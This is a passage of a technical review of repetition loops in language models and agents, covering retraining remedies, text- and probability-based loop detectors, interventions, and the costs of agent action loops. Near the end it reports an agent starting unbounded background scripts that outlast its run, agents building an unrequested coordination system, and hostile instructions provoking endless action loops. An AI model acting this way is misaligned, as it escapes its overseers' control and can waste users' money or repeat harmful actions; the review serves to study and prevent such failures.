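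The team proposes two remedies, FOCUS and RePAIR. FOCUS trains the pruned model to imitate the original, concentrating on predictions where the original is confident, so that less probability shifts to tokens that are unlikely under the original. RePAIR cuts a repetitive output just before the repetition begins and has the original model continue from there. Training then favours this continuation over the repetitive one. Unlike Antidoom, RePAIR can teach the pruned model a continuation that it would not have generated itself.

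The table shows results for a pruned Llama-3.1-8B that continued Wikipedia passages for 100 tokens with top-p at 0.9. An output counts as repetitive if one short phrase makes up at least 30% of it.

| Training after pruning | Repetitive outputs | Perplexity | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3% | 21.7 | 60.4% |
| With unlikelihood training | 5.4% | 21.7 | 61.2% |
| With DITTO | 5.3% | 22.1 | 60.6% |
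| With RePAIR | 2.2% | 22.1 | 61.4% |
| FOCUS | 1.7% | 22.3 | 60.0% |
| FOCUS and RePAIR | 0.6% | 23.1 | 60.9% |

FOCUS and RePAIR clearly reduced repetition but slightly increased perplexity. RePAIR worked nearly as well with about 4,000 pairs of continuations as with all 12,000. The outputs were much shorter than a chain of thought, so a developer repairing a pruned reasoning model would need to repeat the test on long problems.

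### When to retrain

Decoding changes are worth trying before retraining because they take little effort and are easy to reverse. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) added a presence penalty of 1.5 to a pruned reasoning model. The number of problems solved rose from 71 to 86, and loops that reached the limit fell from 44 to 25. The penalty covered the last 20,480 tokens because many repeated blocks were longer than the server's default window of 64 tokens. If an attempt loops, sampling another may also solve the problem.

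Retraining is worth more in these cases:

- The developer releases the model for others to run and cannot control their decoding settings.
- Penalties that stop the loops also damage mathematics, copying or structured output.
- The task works best at a low temperature, where the model loops most.
- Loops waste a large share of the computation. If 10% of outputs loop for 30,000 tokens and the rest average 6,000, the loops account for 36% of all tokens.

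Antidoom is a poor choice if the main problem is missing steps. A student model that writes far more than its teacher even when it doesn't loop probably needs better training examples, including ones that move on to untried approaches. Users without access to the model's weights can't retrain it.

### Checking for lost ability

Retraining can raise a model's overall score while making it worse at problems it could already finish. Suppose a model loops on 20 of 100 problems and solves 60 of the other 80. After retraining, it solves 8 of the 20 and 56 of the 80, so its score rises from 60 to 64 even though it solves four fewer of the problems it didn't loop on before. The developer should therefore report the two groups separately and use several outputs per problem, so that a problem's group doesn't depend on a single chance result.

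General benchmarks can also miss specific losses. Lazaridis and colleagues found no statistically detectable decline on these benchmarks after editing neurons in the Gemma 4 models, although one edit made the smallest model's lists less complete. In the tests of unwanted phrases, DPO with the longer list lowered the school mathematics score by only 2.4 percentage points but nearly halved the score for long stories.

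The developer should compare the original and retrained models on new prompts, using the same settings for both, and include these checks:

- Exact copying, and questions whose answers appear earlier in the prompt, to test whether the model can still reuse its context.
- Problems where the original model made a mistake and corrected it, to test whether useful rechecking has survived.
- Long outputs at several temperatures, with the share that finish as well as the loop rate.
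- Perplexity on ordinary documents. Quazim0t0 first measured it on joined-up prompt fragments and got a rise of 21.8%, compared with 15.4% on a standard text collection.
- A sample of outputs read by a person. Quazim0t0 had reported loop rates of 0% for models that still repeated sentences with small changes, because the detector looked only for exact cycles.

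## Detecting and cutting a loop during generation

If a loop starts 5,000 tokens into a 30,000-token budget, the model wastes the remaining 25,000 tokens unless a program detects and stops it. Anyone who receives the output can run a detector that uses only the text. Detectors that use token probabilities or internal states can catch some loops earlier, but usually only the model's operator has access to that data.

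### Detectors that read the text

The simplest detector checks whether the output ends in a sequence of tokens that repeats back to back. vLLM, a program that runs open models, has a built-in version, described in its *sampling params* documentation. The operator sets the minimum and maximum length of the sequence and the number of repeats that counts as a loop. When vLLM finds a match, it ends the output.

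The delay is the length of the repeated sequence times the number of repeats the detector requires. If it requires three repeats, it catches a 10-token sentence after 30 tokens, but a 2,000-token argument only after 6,000. It misses sequences longer than the operator's limit and loops in which even one token changes each time. Removing predictable changes before the comparison helps it catch some of these changing loops. Lazaridis and colleagues strip list markers, capital letters and extra spaces from each line, so their detector can catch a numbered list that gives "Volans" for every entry.

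Other detectors measure how repetitive a stretch of text is without looking for a particular sequence. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies two such measures to the latest 256 tokens. The first is the number of distinct tokens divided by the total, which triggers a warning below 0.2. The second is the size of the text after compression, as in a zip file, which triggers a warning below 12% of the original size.

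Both measures can detect loops whose wording changes slightly, but they can miss long cycles. The first gives a warning only if the window holds at most 51 different tokens, so a repeated paragraph with 80 different tokens never triggers it. If that paragraph is 120 tokens long, the window holds only about two copies, which is probably too few for the second measure.

Measuring repetition over the whole output makes the detection delay much longer. *RATIO* (2026), a study of quantised reasoning models, calculates the share of four-token sequences that occur more than once anywhere in an output, and treats 80% as a sign of heavy repetition. Mathematics scores high on such measures even without a loop. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) found values above 60% for a similar measure on correct answers. If a model writes 10,000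 tokens of normal reasoning at 60% and then starts to loop, the share reaches 80% only after another 10,000 tokens.

Tables and lists of cases cause false alarms. The labelling guide in *Right On Q* (2026) counts a list that goes on upward without end as a loop, but not a table of values from 2 to 20 that leads to an answer. A text detector can't distinguish the two while the model is still on row 12. Requiring more repeats reduces false alarms but delays detection.

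Detecting semantic loops requires comparing meanings. An embedding model can turn each paragraph into a list of numbers, so paragraphs with similar meanings get similar numbers. Checking every pair among 400 paragraphs takes 79,800 comparisons, and Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, considered this approach too slow to use during generation.

A second language model can also judge whether the first is looping. *NeuReasoner* (2026) gives a judge model a list of signs to look for over at least three consecutive paragraphs, including rewriting one equation in different forms, alternating between two approaches, and retesting cases. A judge can catch loops whose repetitions share few words, but each check takes extra computation.

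### Detectors that read token probabilities

A looping model becomes very confident, so LoopGuard counts how many tokens in a row have a most likely choice with a probability above 0.9, and gives a warning after about six. This signal can appear within the first few copies of the repeated text, but predictable stretches of ordinary text, such as formatting, can also trigger it. When Xu, Wu and colleagues used the signal alone, 21% of its alarms came early in the output, before clear repetition. The share was 2% for the full system, which also uses the two text measures and checks that repetition persists.

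High confidence is also a poor sign of a semantic loop, because the wording still varies. The method in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) instead ends the reasoning when an unusual number of uncertain tokens suggests that the model is stuck. This fits the bursts of words such as "Wait" that Duan and colleagues found before loops, but the signal would disappear once exact repetition began.

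Ettifouri and colleagues argue that token log-probability is the wrong basis for a detector. They analyse a statistic that adds the log-probability of the chosen token to the entropy at that step:

D = log p + H.

Entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens the model might choose. D therefore averages zero whenever the model samples from its own probabilities, whether its reasoning is right or wrong. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. D is 0.22 if the model picks the first and −1.98 if it picks the second, and the average weighted by those probabilities is zero. In a loop where the next token has a probability of 0.9999, D is only about 0.001, so a running total hardly changes. In tests on artificial token streams, a detector based on this total raised an alarm in 63% of healthy streams but only 42% of confident loops.

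The argument is sound, but it rules out only this statistic. Entropy alone still falls sharply in a loop, so LoopGuard's confidence signal is somewhat informative. But probabilities can't show whether a confident model is looping or correctly copying a formula, so Ettifouri and colleagues built a score that depends mostly on the text. It weights the share of recent text covered by repeated sequences at 0.7 and sudden rises in entropy at 0.3.

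### Adding up weak signals with CUSUM

A single high score may be noise, while several moderately high scores in a row are better evidence. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a reference value r:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where xᵢ is the latest score. The total never falls below zero, so a long stretch of normal text can't cancel out later evidence. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold h for a set number of steps.

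The table uses made-up scores for eight sentences, with r at 0.2, h at 1.0 and an alarm after three sentences in a row above h.

| Sentence | Score | Running total | Sentences in a row above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3, alarm |

Sentence 2 has the highest score but does not trigger an alarm, because the next two scores are low. The steady run of scores starting at sentence 5 triggers the alarm.

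The reference value, r, has a large effect on how often the alarm goes off. Ettifouri and colleagues applied a version of CUSUM to their combined score, using the 1.5B distilled Qwen model on 100 school mathematics problems. They first set r to 0.15, below the score's average of 0.23 in healthy outputs, so the total kept rising and the alarm went off in 93% to 95% of all outputs. They then raised r to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in healthy outputs. With the model compressed to 4 bits, 61% of the alarms were then in failing outputs, and the detector caught 46% of the failures. Most of these failures were not verbatim loops, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the detector finds loops.

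### Predicting a loop before the words repeat

Duan and colleagues apply CUSUM to the model's internal states. They average the final-layer states over each sentence, and a linear classifier scores the average by taking a weighted sum of its values, with learned weights. Classifiers of this kind distinguished established statement loops from normal text with over 98% accuracy, but predicting a loop before exact repetition begins is harder.

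For each model, the team set r to the average score in normal outputs and h to 1.2 to 1.5 times the highest total in a set of normal outputs. The total had to stay above h for three to five sentences in a row to trigger an alarm. The table shows results on LoopBench under greedy decoding. About half of the test outputs contained a loop. The last two columns show the results when a single sentence above h triggered an alarm.

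| Model | Loops predicted | False alarms | Average warning, in tokens | Loops predicted, one sentence | False alarms, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 24% | 1,664 | 82% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72% | 30% | 1,306 | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 30% | 1,815 | 72% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 32% | 1,751 | 82% | 48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74% | 28% | 1,421 | 84% | 62% |

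The warnings came early enough to be useful, but the false alarm rates were surprisingly high. The team calibrated the method on 50 normal outputs per model. If the test outputs had resembled those, a new normal output would have exceeded the highest of the 50 totals only about 2% of the time. The calibration outputs were probably not representative, so operators should calibrate on a larger sample of real traffic. The method also covers only statement loops, not numerical ones.

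### A classifier at paragraph breaks

Xie and colleagues read the model's internal state only at the blank line after each paragraph. To train their classifier, they collected 1,000 outputs from each model and used an embedding model to find paragraphs almost identical to one of the previous 100. They labelled everything after the first run of such paragraphs as repetitive. During generation, the detector raises an alarm when the classifier scores two longer paragraphs in a row, or five very short ones, above 0.5. It adds at most about 0.4% to generation time.

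The classifier can respond late. On one problem, the 7B distilled Qwen model had to add 6,270 and 3,737, which makes 10,007, but it kept returning to a step-by-step sum that gave 9,997. The classifier's score for this repeated sum was almost zero at paragraph 209, 0.00004 at paragraph 255 and 1.000 by paragraph 430. The training labels may explain part of the delay, since they count only near-copies as repetition.

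### How often an alarm is real

When loops are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs contain a loop, and a detector catches 95% of loops but also flags 2% of normal outputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are real. If 10% of the outputs contained loops, 84% of the alarms would be real.

Duan and colleagues' detector for the 7B model would be much less reliable if only 1% of responses looped. It detects 74% of loops and raises false alarms on 24% of other responses. Across 10,000 responses, it would raise 74 correct alarms and 2,376 false ones, so only 3% of alarms would be correct. Their method makes more sense for tasks that often cause loops.

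The false alarm rate also depends on how often the detector checks. If it checks once per paragraph, and each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, an output with 600 paragraphs has a 6% chance of at least one. Testers should therefore report false alarms per output.

A second detector can confirm an alarm before the program acts. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 correct alarms and 4 false ones would remain in the first example. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same repetitive calculations, so the improvement would be smaller.

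The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Suppose looping outputs use 30,000 tokens each and normal outputs average 6,000. In the first example, stopping at every alarm would save less than 5% of all tokens but cut off 2% of normal outputs.

### Stopping or asking for an answer

Stopping generation saves the rest of the budget but usually leaves the user without an answer. Xie and colleagues tested the 7B model at a temperature of 0.6 and found that stopping outputs when the detector raised an alarm lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 90.8% to 83.2% on MATH-500. Many of those outputs would have reached the correct answer if they had continued.

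A gentler response is to ask the model to answer with what it has. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" into 50 loops of each type per model, then counted how many outputs finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens. When the sentence came after 20 repeats of a numerical loop, 58% to 80% of outputs finished, depending on the model. For statement loops, the range was 58% to 82% after three repeats and 66% to 88% when the early-warning method triggered the request. Acting early raised the share by 2 to 8 percentage points per model, or one to four outputs out of 50. The team did not report how many of the answers were correct, and a model that has not solved the problem may guess.

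### Cutting the repetition and resuming

Word Salad Chopper removes text at the alarm and adds the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then continues with a new budget, usually 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for three DeepSeek distilled models under greedy decoding, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model | GSM8K: tokens saved | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens saved | MATH-500: accuracy | GPQA Diamond: tokens saved | GPQA Diamond: accuracy |
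|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 43% | +0.6 | 48% | +0.4 | 57% | −1.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | +0.5 | 31% | −0.8 | 54% | −2.5 |
| Llama 8B | 25% | +0.1 | 34% | +1.2 | 39% | 0.0 |

These savings are large, and the changes in accuracy are small. The biggest drop, 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond, is five questions. At a temperature of 0.6, which is closer to normal use, the method saved only 1% to 27% of tokens, and accuracy changed by between −1.7 and +0.5 points.

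The benefit is smaller at temperature 0.6 because cutting often interrupts reasoning that would have recovered by itself. For the 7B model on MATH-500, 90% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were repetitive under greedy decoding, compared with 22% at 0.6. Letting the model resume after the cut restored nearly all the accuracy lost by stopping, raising GSM8K accuracy from 78.2% to 89.7%.

Some outputs looped again after resuming, possibly in some cases because the published pseudocode removes only the latest flagged paragraph and leaves the earlier ones in place. It is safer to resume from the last sentence that added something new, go further back if the loop returns, and limit the number of attempts. The operator should also keep a copy of the removed text, since a monitor may need it.

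Ettifouri and colleagues also go back a set number of tokens, then change the min-p setting. If alarms continue, they add "Wait, let me re-check the previous step." Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for the 4-bit model and from 68% to 72% for the 16-bit one, but neither gain was statistically significant. The outputs also used about 28% more tokens. They acknowledge that adding "Wait" could make matters worse, because other work found that quantised models already overuse such words.

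### Removing the loop from the model's stored attention data

LoopGuard changes what the model can attend to without changing the text already written. During generation, a model stores data about each earlier token, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. When it detects a loop, LoopGuard keeps the data for the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of older tokens, and some recent tokens outside the repeated passages. It discards the rest, so the loop can no longer influence the next prediction. If the repetition soon returns, LoopGuard keeps fewer recent tokens.

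Xu, Wu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, on prompts designed to cause loops. Their test set, LoopBench, is unrelated to Duan and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. When all the stored data was kept, 94% to 100% of outputs looped, depending on the model and task. LoopGuard reduced this to 1.3–2.7% and cut the average output length from about 2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500.

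The reduction is large but probably overstates the benefit. The team counted an output as a loop only if it nearly reached the 2,500-token limit and failed the same two text measures that LoopGuard uses for its alarms. They did not report whether the finished outputs on these prompts were correct. LoopGuard also intervened an average of 4.8 times per output, so the models often started repeating themselves again.

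On a separate question-answering test, LoopGuard scored 53.6, against 50.5 when the model kept all its stored data, so the method did not harm ordinary use there. Long reasoning could be more difficult, because LoopGuard's limit of 1,024 stored tokens would keep only about 5% of a 20,000-token chain of thought, and the discarded part might include a result the model needs. The team acknowledges that the method also misses semantic loops, in which the model repeats an idea in different words.

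### Raising the temperature briefly

Briefly raising the temperature keeps all the earlier reasoning but may not get the model out of the loop. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested a rule that always keeps the two most probable tokens, so that truncation can't leave the repeating token as the only choice. At a temperature of 1, the rule made almost no difference, because the second token can have a probability as low as one in a million.

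At a temperature of 2, that probability rises to about one in 1,000. Keeping the temperature there for 100 tokens would give the model about a 10% chance of leaving the loop. If top-p still excludes every token that would leave the loop, the chance is zero. Raising the temperature also helps less the longer the loop has run.

With the temperature kept at 2 for the whole output, the two-token rule and one strict truncation rule together reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 75% to 2%. With four other truncation rules, the text became incoherent, so added randomness can replace a loop with nonsense. Ettifouri and colleagues abandoned an earlier version of their method that raised the temperature at each alarm, because it added randomness when the model had already gone wrong.

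### Restarting from the prompt

A restart removes all the repeated text but also discards any useful work. Under greedy decoding, the model will normally write the same loop again, so the operator has to change the temperature or the prompt. With sampling, a restart works well if loops are rare on that problem. If half of attempts loop, three independent attempts will all loop 12.5% of the time.

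New attempts can also repeat old work. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* that 11% to 17% of the opening tokens in sampled code solutions repeated earlier attempts. Their method instead keeps the opening of an earlier output, chooses a different token where several are plausible, and continues from there. It stops the new branch if 10 tokens in a row match an earlier continuation, and over 85% of the branches stopped this way would have reached the same final answer. An operator could use a similar test to check whether a resumed output is returning to its old loop, though the researchers did not test their method on loops.

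### When the provider hides the reasoning

Some providers return the whole chain of thought, while others hide it or show only a summary. The table shows which responses to a loop an outside developer can use in each case. A provider can use all of them on its own models.

| Response | Provider shows the reasoning | Provider hides the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a detected text loop | Yes, if the text arrives as the model writes it | Only if the loop reaches the visible answer |
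| Set a token or time limit | Yes | Yes |
| Cut and resume | Only if the provider accepts edited reasoning as input | No |
| Change the temperature partway through | Only if the model can resume and the provider allows the setting | No |
| Edit the stored attention data | No | No |
| Restart | Yes | Yes |

When a model's reasoning is hidden, the main warning signs of a loop are a long wait and a high token count. Neither is good evidence, because a hard problem can also require long reasoning. A developer should set a limit based on how long successful outputs usually take for the same task, and retry with a shorter or clearer prompt if the model exceeds it.

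A restart should also leave out the failed output, because repeated text in the conversation can start the loop again. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini sometimes breaks down, writes spam text and can no longer recover*, Maqwr reported this kind of failure, and a reply suggested starting a new conversation.

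## How agents get stuck repeating actions, and what it costs

A failed tool call can lead to an action loop in much the same way that repeated text sustains a text loop. After each call, the harness adds the call and its result to the model's context. If the call failed, the error message should make the model less likely to repeat it, but having the exact wording of the call in the context makes repetition more likely.

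### From one failed call to the next

In an example from *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. The conversion worked, but the model wrote the number in the save command as "str(54.6806)", and the tool rejected it. The model then repeated exactly the same call on each of its four remaining steps.

To find the cause, Gumaan measured the probability of a wrong call just before an agent made it and again after the harness had recorded the failure. The main test used simulated office tools, such as contacts and calendars, and six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Gumaan created each wrong call by altering a correct one, for example by dropping an argument, so every model faced the same mistakes. The measure was

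log P(call | context with the failure) − log P(call | context before it).

Recording the failure raised the log-probability of the failed call in all six models, whereas a useful error message should lower it. The average increase was 17.4 for a whole call and about 1.03 per token, so each token of the failed call became, on average, about 2.8 times (e^1.03) as likely.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Under greedy decoding, the models would have repeated it exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The rate was 43% for the smallest model and zero for two others.

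Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement separated the effect of the call's wording from that of the message. For the largest model, the total effect was 13.9, with 11.7 from the wording and 2.2 from the error message. Overall, the wording accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, the error messages slightly reduced repetition, but the wording of the failed program increased it by far more.

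The table shows how changes to the record affected two of the models, on average. Positive numbers mean the model became more likely to repeat the call than with the usual record.

| Change to the record of the failure | Change in log-probability of a repeat |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.3 |
| Fuller error message with a hint | −0.2 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.7 |
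| Same call fails twice | +3.3 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.0 |
| Short description in place of the call | −16.4 |

The first two changes were too small to distinguish from zero, which is good evidence that these models were not repeating calls simply because the error messages were unclear. Each further failure also made another repeat more likely, just as repetition reinforces itself in ordinary text.

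The same may not happen in large models. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, and a line fitted to the six results would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against relying on the 38 billion figure.

### When an action changes nothing

A loop can also persist without an error message. *Probing an Embodied LLM* used the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts, in which the positions of some parts block others. The agent has to learn which parts block which by trying to move them. If it tries a blocked part, nothing moves, so its next observation matches the last one and gives it no new reason to choose differently.

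In a simulation with accurate observations, GPT-4o solved the puzzle within 20 steps in 23% of trials, and about 80% of trials contained a loop. The researchers then gave the agent false reports of its actions at random. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved the puzzle in about 66% of trials, and loops were about 26% less common.

A report that is wrong 40% of the time is little better than a coin toss, so the agent did better with almost no useful feedback than with perfect feedback. The likely reason is that false reports made the situation look different after each attempt, which broke the cycle, though the researchers describe this only as a candidate explanation. They ran 30 trials at each setting, and changing the reports may have affected the agent in other ways too.

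A test with a real robot gave a similar but weaker result. OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received camera images or an exact description. It needed up to 15 steps with the description but only 11 with ordinary images, although it misread about 22% of the outcomes in those images. Both models are now old, and the puzzle had only one layout.

Failed searches can also lead an agent to repeat itself. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash that had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. It asked that question directly, then asked for the occupations of "director John Schlesinger", then for those of "John Schlesinger". All three searches failed. The agent had run out of different ways to ask the question, and it repeated the third search instead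 of trying another approach.

### Faults in the harness and the environment

Some loops come from the harness, the code that runs the model as an agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* analysed the source code of 6,549 agent projects and found 74 possible endless loops in 47 of them. In one project, the code called the model repeatedly with no limit on attempts, time or context size. Many of the loops began when a program could not read or validate the model's output and sent the task back to the model. A better model might cause fewer of these errors, but the code would still have no limit.

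Other loops come from a broken tool or an error message that does not explain what to change. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking challenges that government AI safety institutes and similar bodies gave to agents running on two open models, labelled E and F. One prompt told the agents to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, the agent could not download a file because its test computer could not find the website, although the file opened in a browser.

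A keyword search for messages such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout" found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An agent can't tell from these messages whether to wait, correct the call or try something else. The faults did not make the tasks impossible, and a more capable agent might have found another route.

A mismatch between the instructions and the tools can also greatly increase token use. When the testers removed the Python tool but left its mention in the prompt, token use on one set of tasks rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Both models sometimes tried to call the missing tool, although they could still run Python from the command line.

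The logs can help to separate these causes.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats a wrong call although another would work | The wording of the earlier call | Whether the model chooses differently when a short description replaces the call |
| Calls succeed but nothing changes | The model has missed a step | Whether another available call would change the situation |
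| Different calls all fail with the same error | A broken tool or environment | Whether a call known to be correct works |
| Requests repeat without a new decision by the model | Retry code in the harness | Whether the code limits its attempts |

The environment may have been broken for the agent described earlier from the same testing exercise, which kept trying to give up. A working "give up" tool should have ended the run at the first call.

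### How often agents repeat calls

In the joint testing exercise, Model F made the same call with the same arguments on three or more turns in a row in 12.4% of its attempts, compared with 28.9% for Model E. Model E also got stuck repeating plans. In 55.3% of its attempts, two consecutive pieces of reasoning were more than 75% similar by a measure of shared words, compared with 3.6% for Model F.

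Model F's rates may be lower because it gave up more often, not because it recovered better. It gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts, while Model E usually kept going. On the harder set of tasks, Model E reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, compared with 19% for Model F. Doubling the limit led to almost no additional solved tasks.

More varied calls did not solve the problem either. Raising Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 increased its number of different calls by 142%, but its average score fell by 39%.

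Otani and colleagues tested newer models on questions that required searching databases or Wikipedia. They measured the share of tasks in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least twice, even if it then recovered. The table shows the results when the agents chose one call at a time. The first three columns cover database tasks, and the last covers tasks that each combine several Wikipedia questions.

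| Model | KQA Pro | GrailQA | GraphQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.0% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 45.5% |

The two reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, had the highest rates of repeated calls, so greater capability does not by itself prevent them. The agent's method also had a large effect. When the same models planned all their calls in advance and revised the plan only after a failure, no rate exceeded 6.3%.

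Repeated calls became more common when the search tool was weaker. With one search result instead of ten, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call in 66.9% of the HotpotQA tasks, and its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. When it planned ahead, it repeated a call in 13.9% of tasks, and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points. This is consistent with the idea that repetition reduces accuracy, though planning ahead may have helped in other ways.

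Counting only identical calls misses agents that keep making small, useless changes to their calls. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined failed runs in which a tool had returned an error. In 48.6% of them, the agent made many more calls without recovering, and in 26.7% it stopped too early or gave an invalid answer. The 48.6% figure includes unsuccessful attempts that were not loops, so it is not a loop rate.

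All four models in the table date from 2025. Stronger agents may repeat calls less often, although Gemini 3.1 Pro agents still looped in Chen and colleagues' study.

### Documented cases

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed cases of agents exceeding their budgets, collected from the public issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 reports, in a wider set of 110 that also includes missing features and requests for spending limits. The exact number of retry-loop reports is uncertain because two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

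In one case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck in a loop during compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation to make room for more text. One user spent $235 in four days, and users filed at least ten other reports of the same pattern between August and December 2025. The largest loss in the collection was about $2,150 for one user, though a loop may not have caused it.

Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before it cost a user money. Developers often fixed the fault within days, but only after someone reported it. The collection can't be used to estimate how common such losses are, because Khan searched for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and people would rarely complain about an overrun that was prevented.

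Agents can also loop with each other. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents on Discord, Ash and Flux. An outsider told each one to respond whenever the other posted and to include a follow-up question. These instructions gave neither agent a reason to stop. They were still exchanging messages after at least nine days and had used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a system for coordinating their work, which nobody had asked for, so the exchange was not purely a loop.

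The researchers set up this test after misreading an earlier exchange. The agents' owner saw them replying to each other, panicked and shut Flux down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. A long exchange between agents is therefore not enough to show that they are sustaining it themselves.

### The cost of wasted calls

Long tasks give an agent more chances to get stuck. As an illustration, suppose that an agent has a 0.5% chance of entering a loop at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one loop in n steps is

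1 − 0.995ⁿ.

If an agent has an independent 0.5% chance of getting stuck at each step, its chance of getting stuck at some point is 22% over 50 steps and 63% over 200. To keep the risk over 200 steps to 5%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.026%, or roughly 1 in 3,900.

Steps in a real run are not independent, because an error or a hard task raises the risk for the steps that follow. If the same average risk is concentrated in a few difficult runs, fewer than 63% of runs will loop. Developers should measure whole runs of realistic length instead of extrapolating from short tests.

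The cost per call also grows, because the harness normally sends the whole context again each time. As a second illustration, suppose that an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and makes 100 calls, each of which adds 500 tokens. The total input is

100 × 10,000 + 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 3,475,000 tokens.

The calls add 50,000 tokens of new text, but the model processes about 3.5 million. With 200 calls, it processes 11.95 million, or 3.4 times as much. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the cost rises from about $10 to $36. Discounts for text that the provider has recently processed can reduce the bill.

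*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) measured this growth in a system meant to waste the tokens of scammers who use AI. One task fed the model's earlier work and self-criticism back to it in every round. It had used 6,976 tokens after 5 rounds and 1,333,546 after 50, or 191 times as many. From round 15, every call reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so token use per round stopped rising. Another task, in which the text per round stayed fairly steady in length, used only 304,447 tokens in 50 rounds.

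### Repeating an action that has effects

Wasted tokens cost money, but a repeated action can also do harm outside the model. The harm depends on whether doing the action twice has a different result from doing it once. The table gives made-up examples.

| Call made five times | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Wasted tokens |
| Delete the file "draft.txt" | One deletion and four errors |
| Delete the oldest backup | Five lost backups |
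| Pay a supplier $200 | $1,000 paid instead of $200 |

The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of the damage. An agent that reads a page 500 times may cost less than one that makes a single extra payment.

Timeouts are especially risky. If a payment goes through but the reply is lost, the agent sees the same timeout as if the payment had failed. Trying again is reasonable if the payment failed, but if it went through, the agent pays the supplier twice.

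An agent may also repeat a call that its record shows as successful. In a version of Gumaan's test, the record falsely reported that the wrong call had worked. This raised the log-probability of writing the call again by 16.6 on average, nearly as much as the 17.4 after a reported failure. The test covered only small models and involved no real payments, but it suggests that a success message may not be enough to prevent a repeat.

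Some loop detectors would miss repeated payments. Chen and colleagues' rule requires the same result each time, so it would never flag repeated calls to a payment tool that returns a new receipt number for every payment.

An agent can also start a process that outlasts its own run. In *Agents of Chaos*, the outsider asked Ash to keep updating and checking a file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. A limit on the agent's turns would not have stopped these scripts.

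Breaking a loop does not always make an agent safer. Gumaan points out that an agent that tries new actions after a failure may do more damage than one that keeps repeating the same failing call.

### Loops provoked by an attacker

An attacker who causes a loop can make someone else pay for the computation, slow down the service for other users or make it unavailable. Causing a loop doesn't always require technical skill, since the person who started the exchange between Ash and Flux did not own either agent. *Agents of Chaos* also cites earlier work in which hostile instructions caused endless action loops in more than 80% of attempts.

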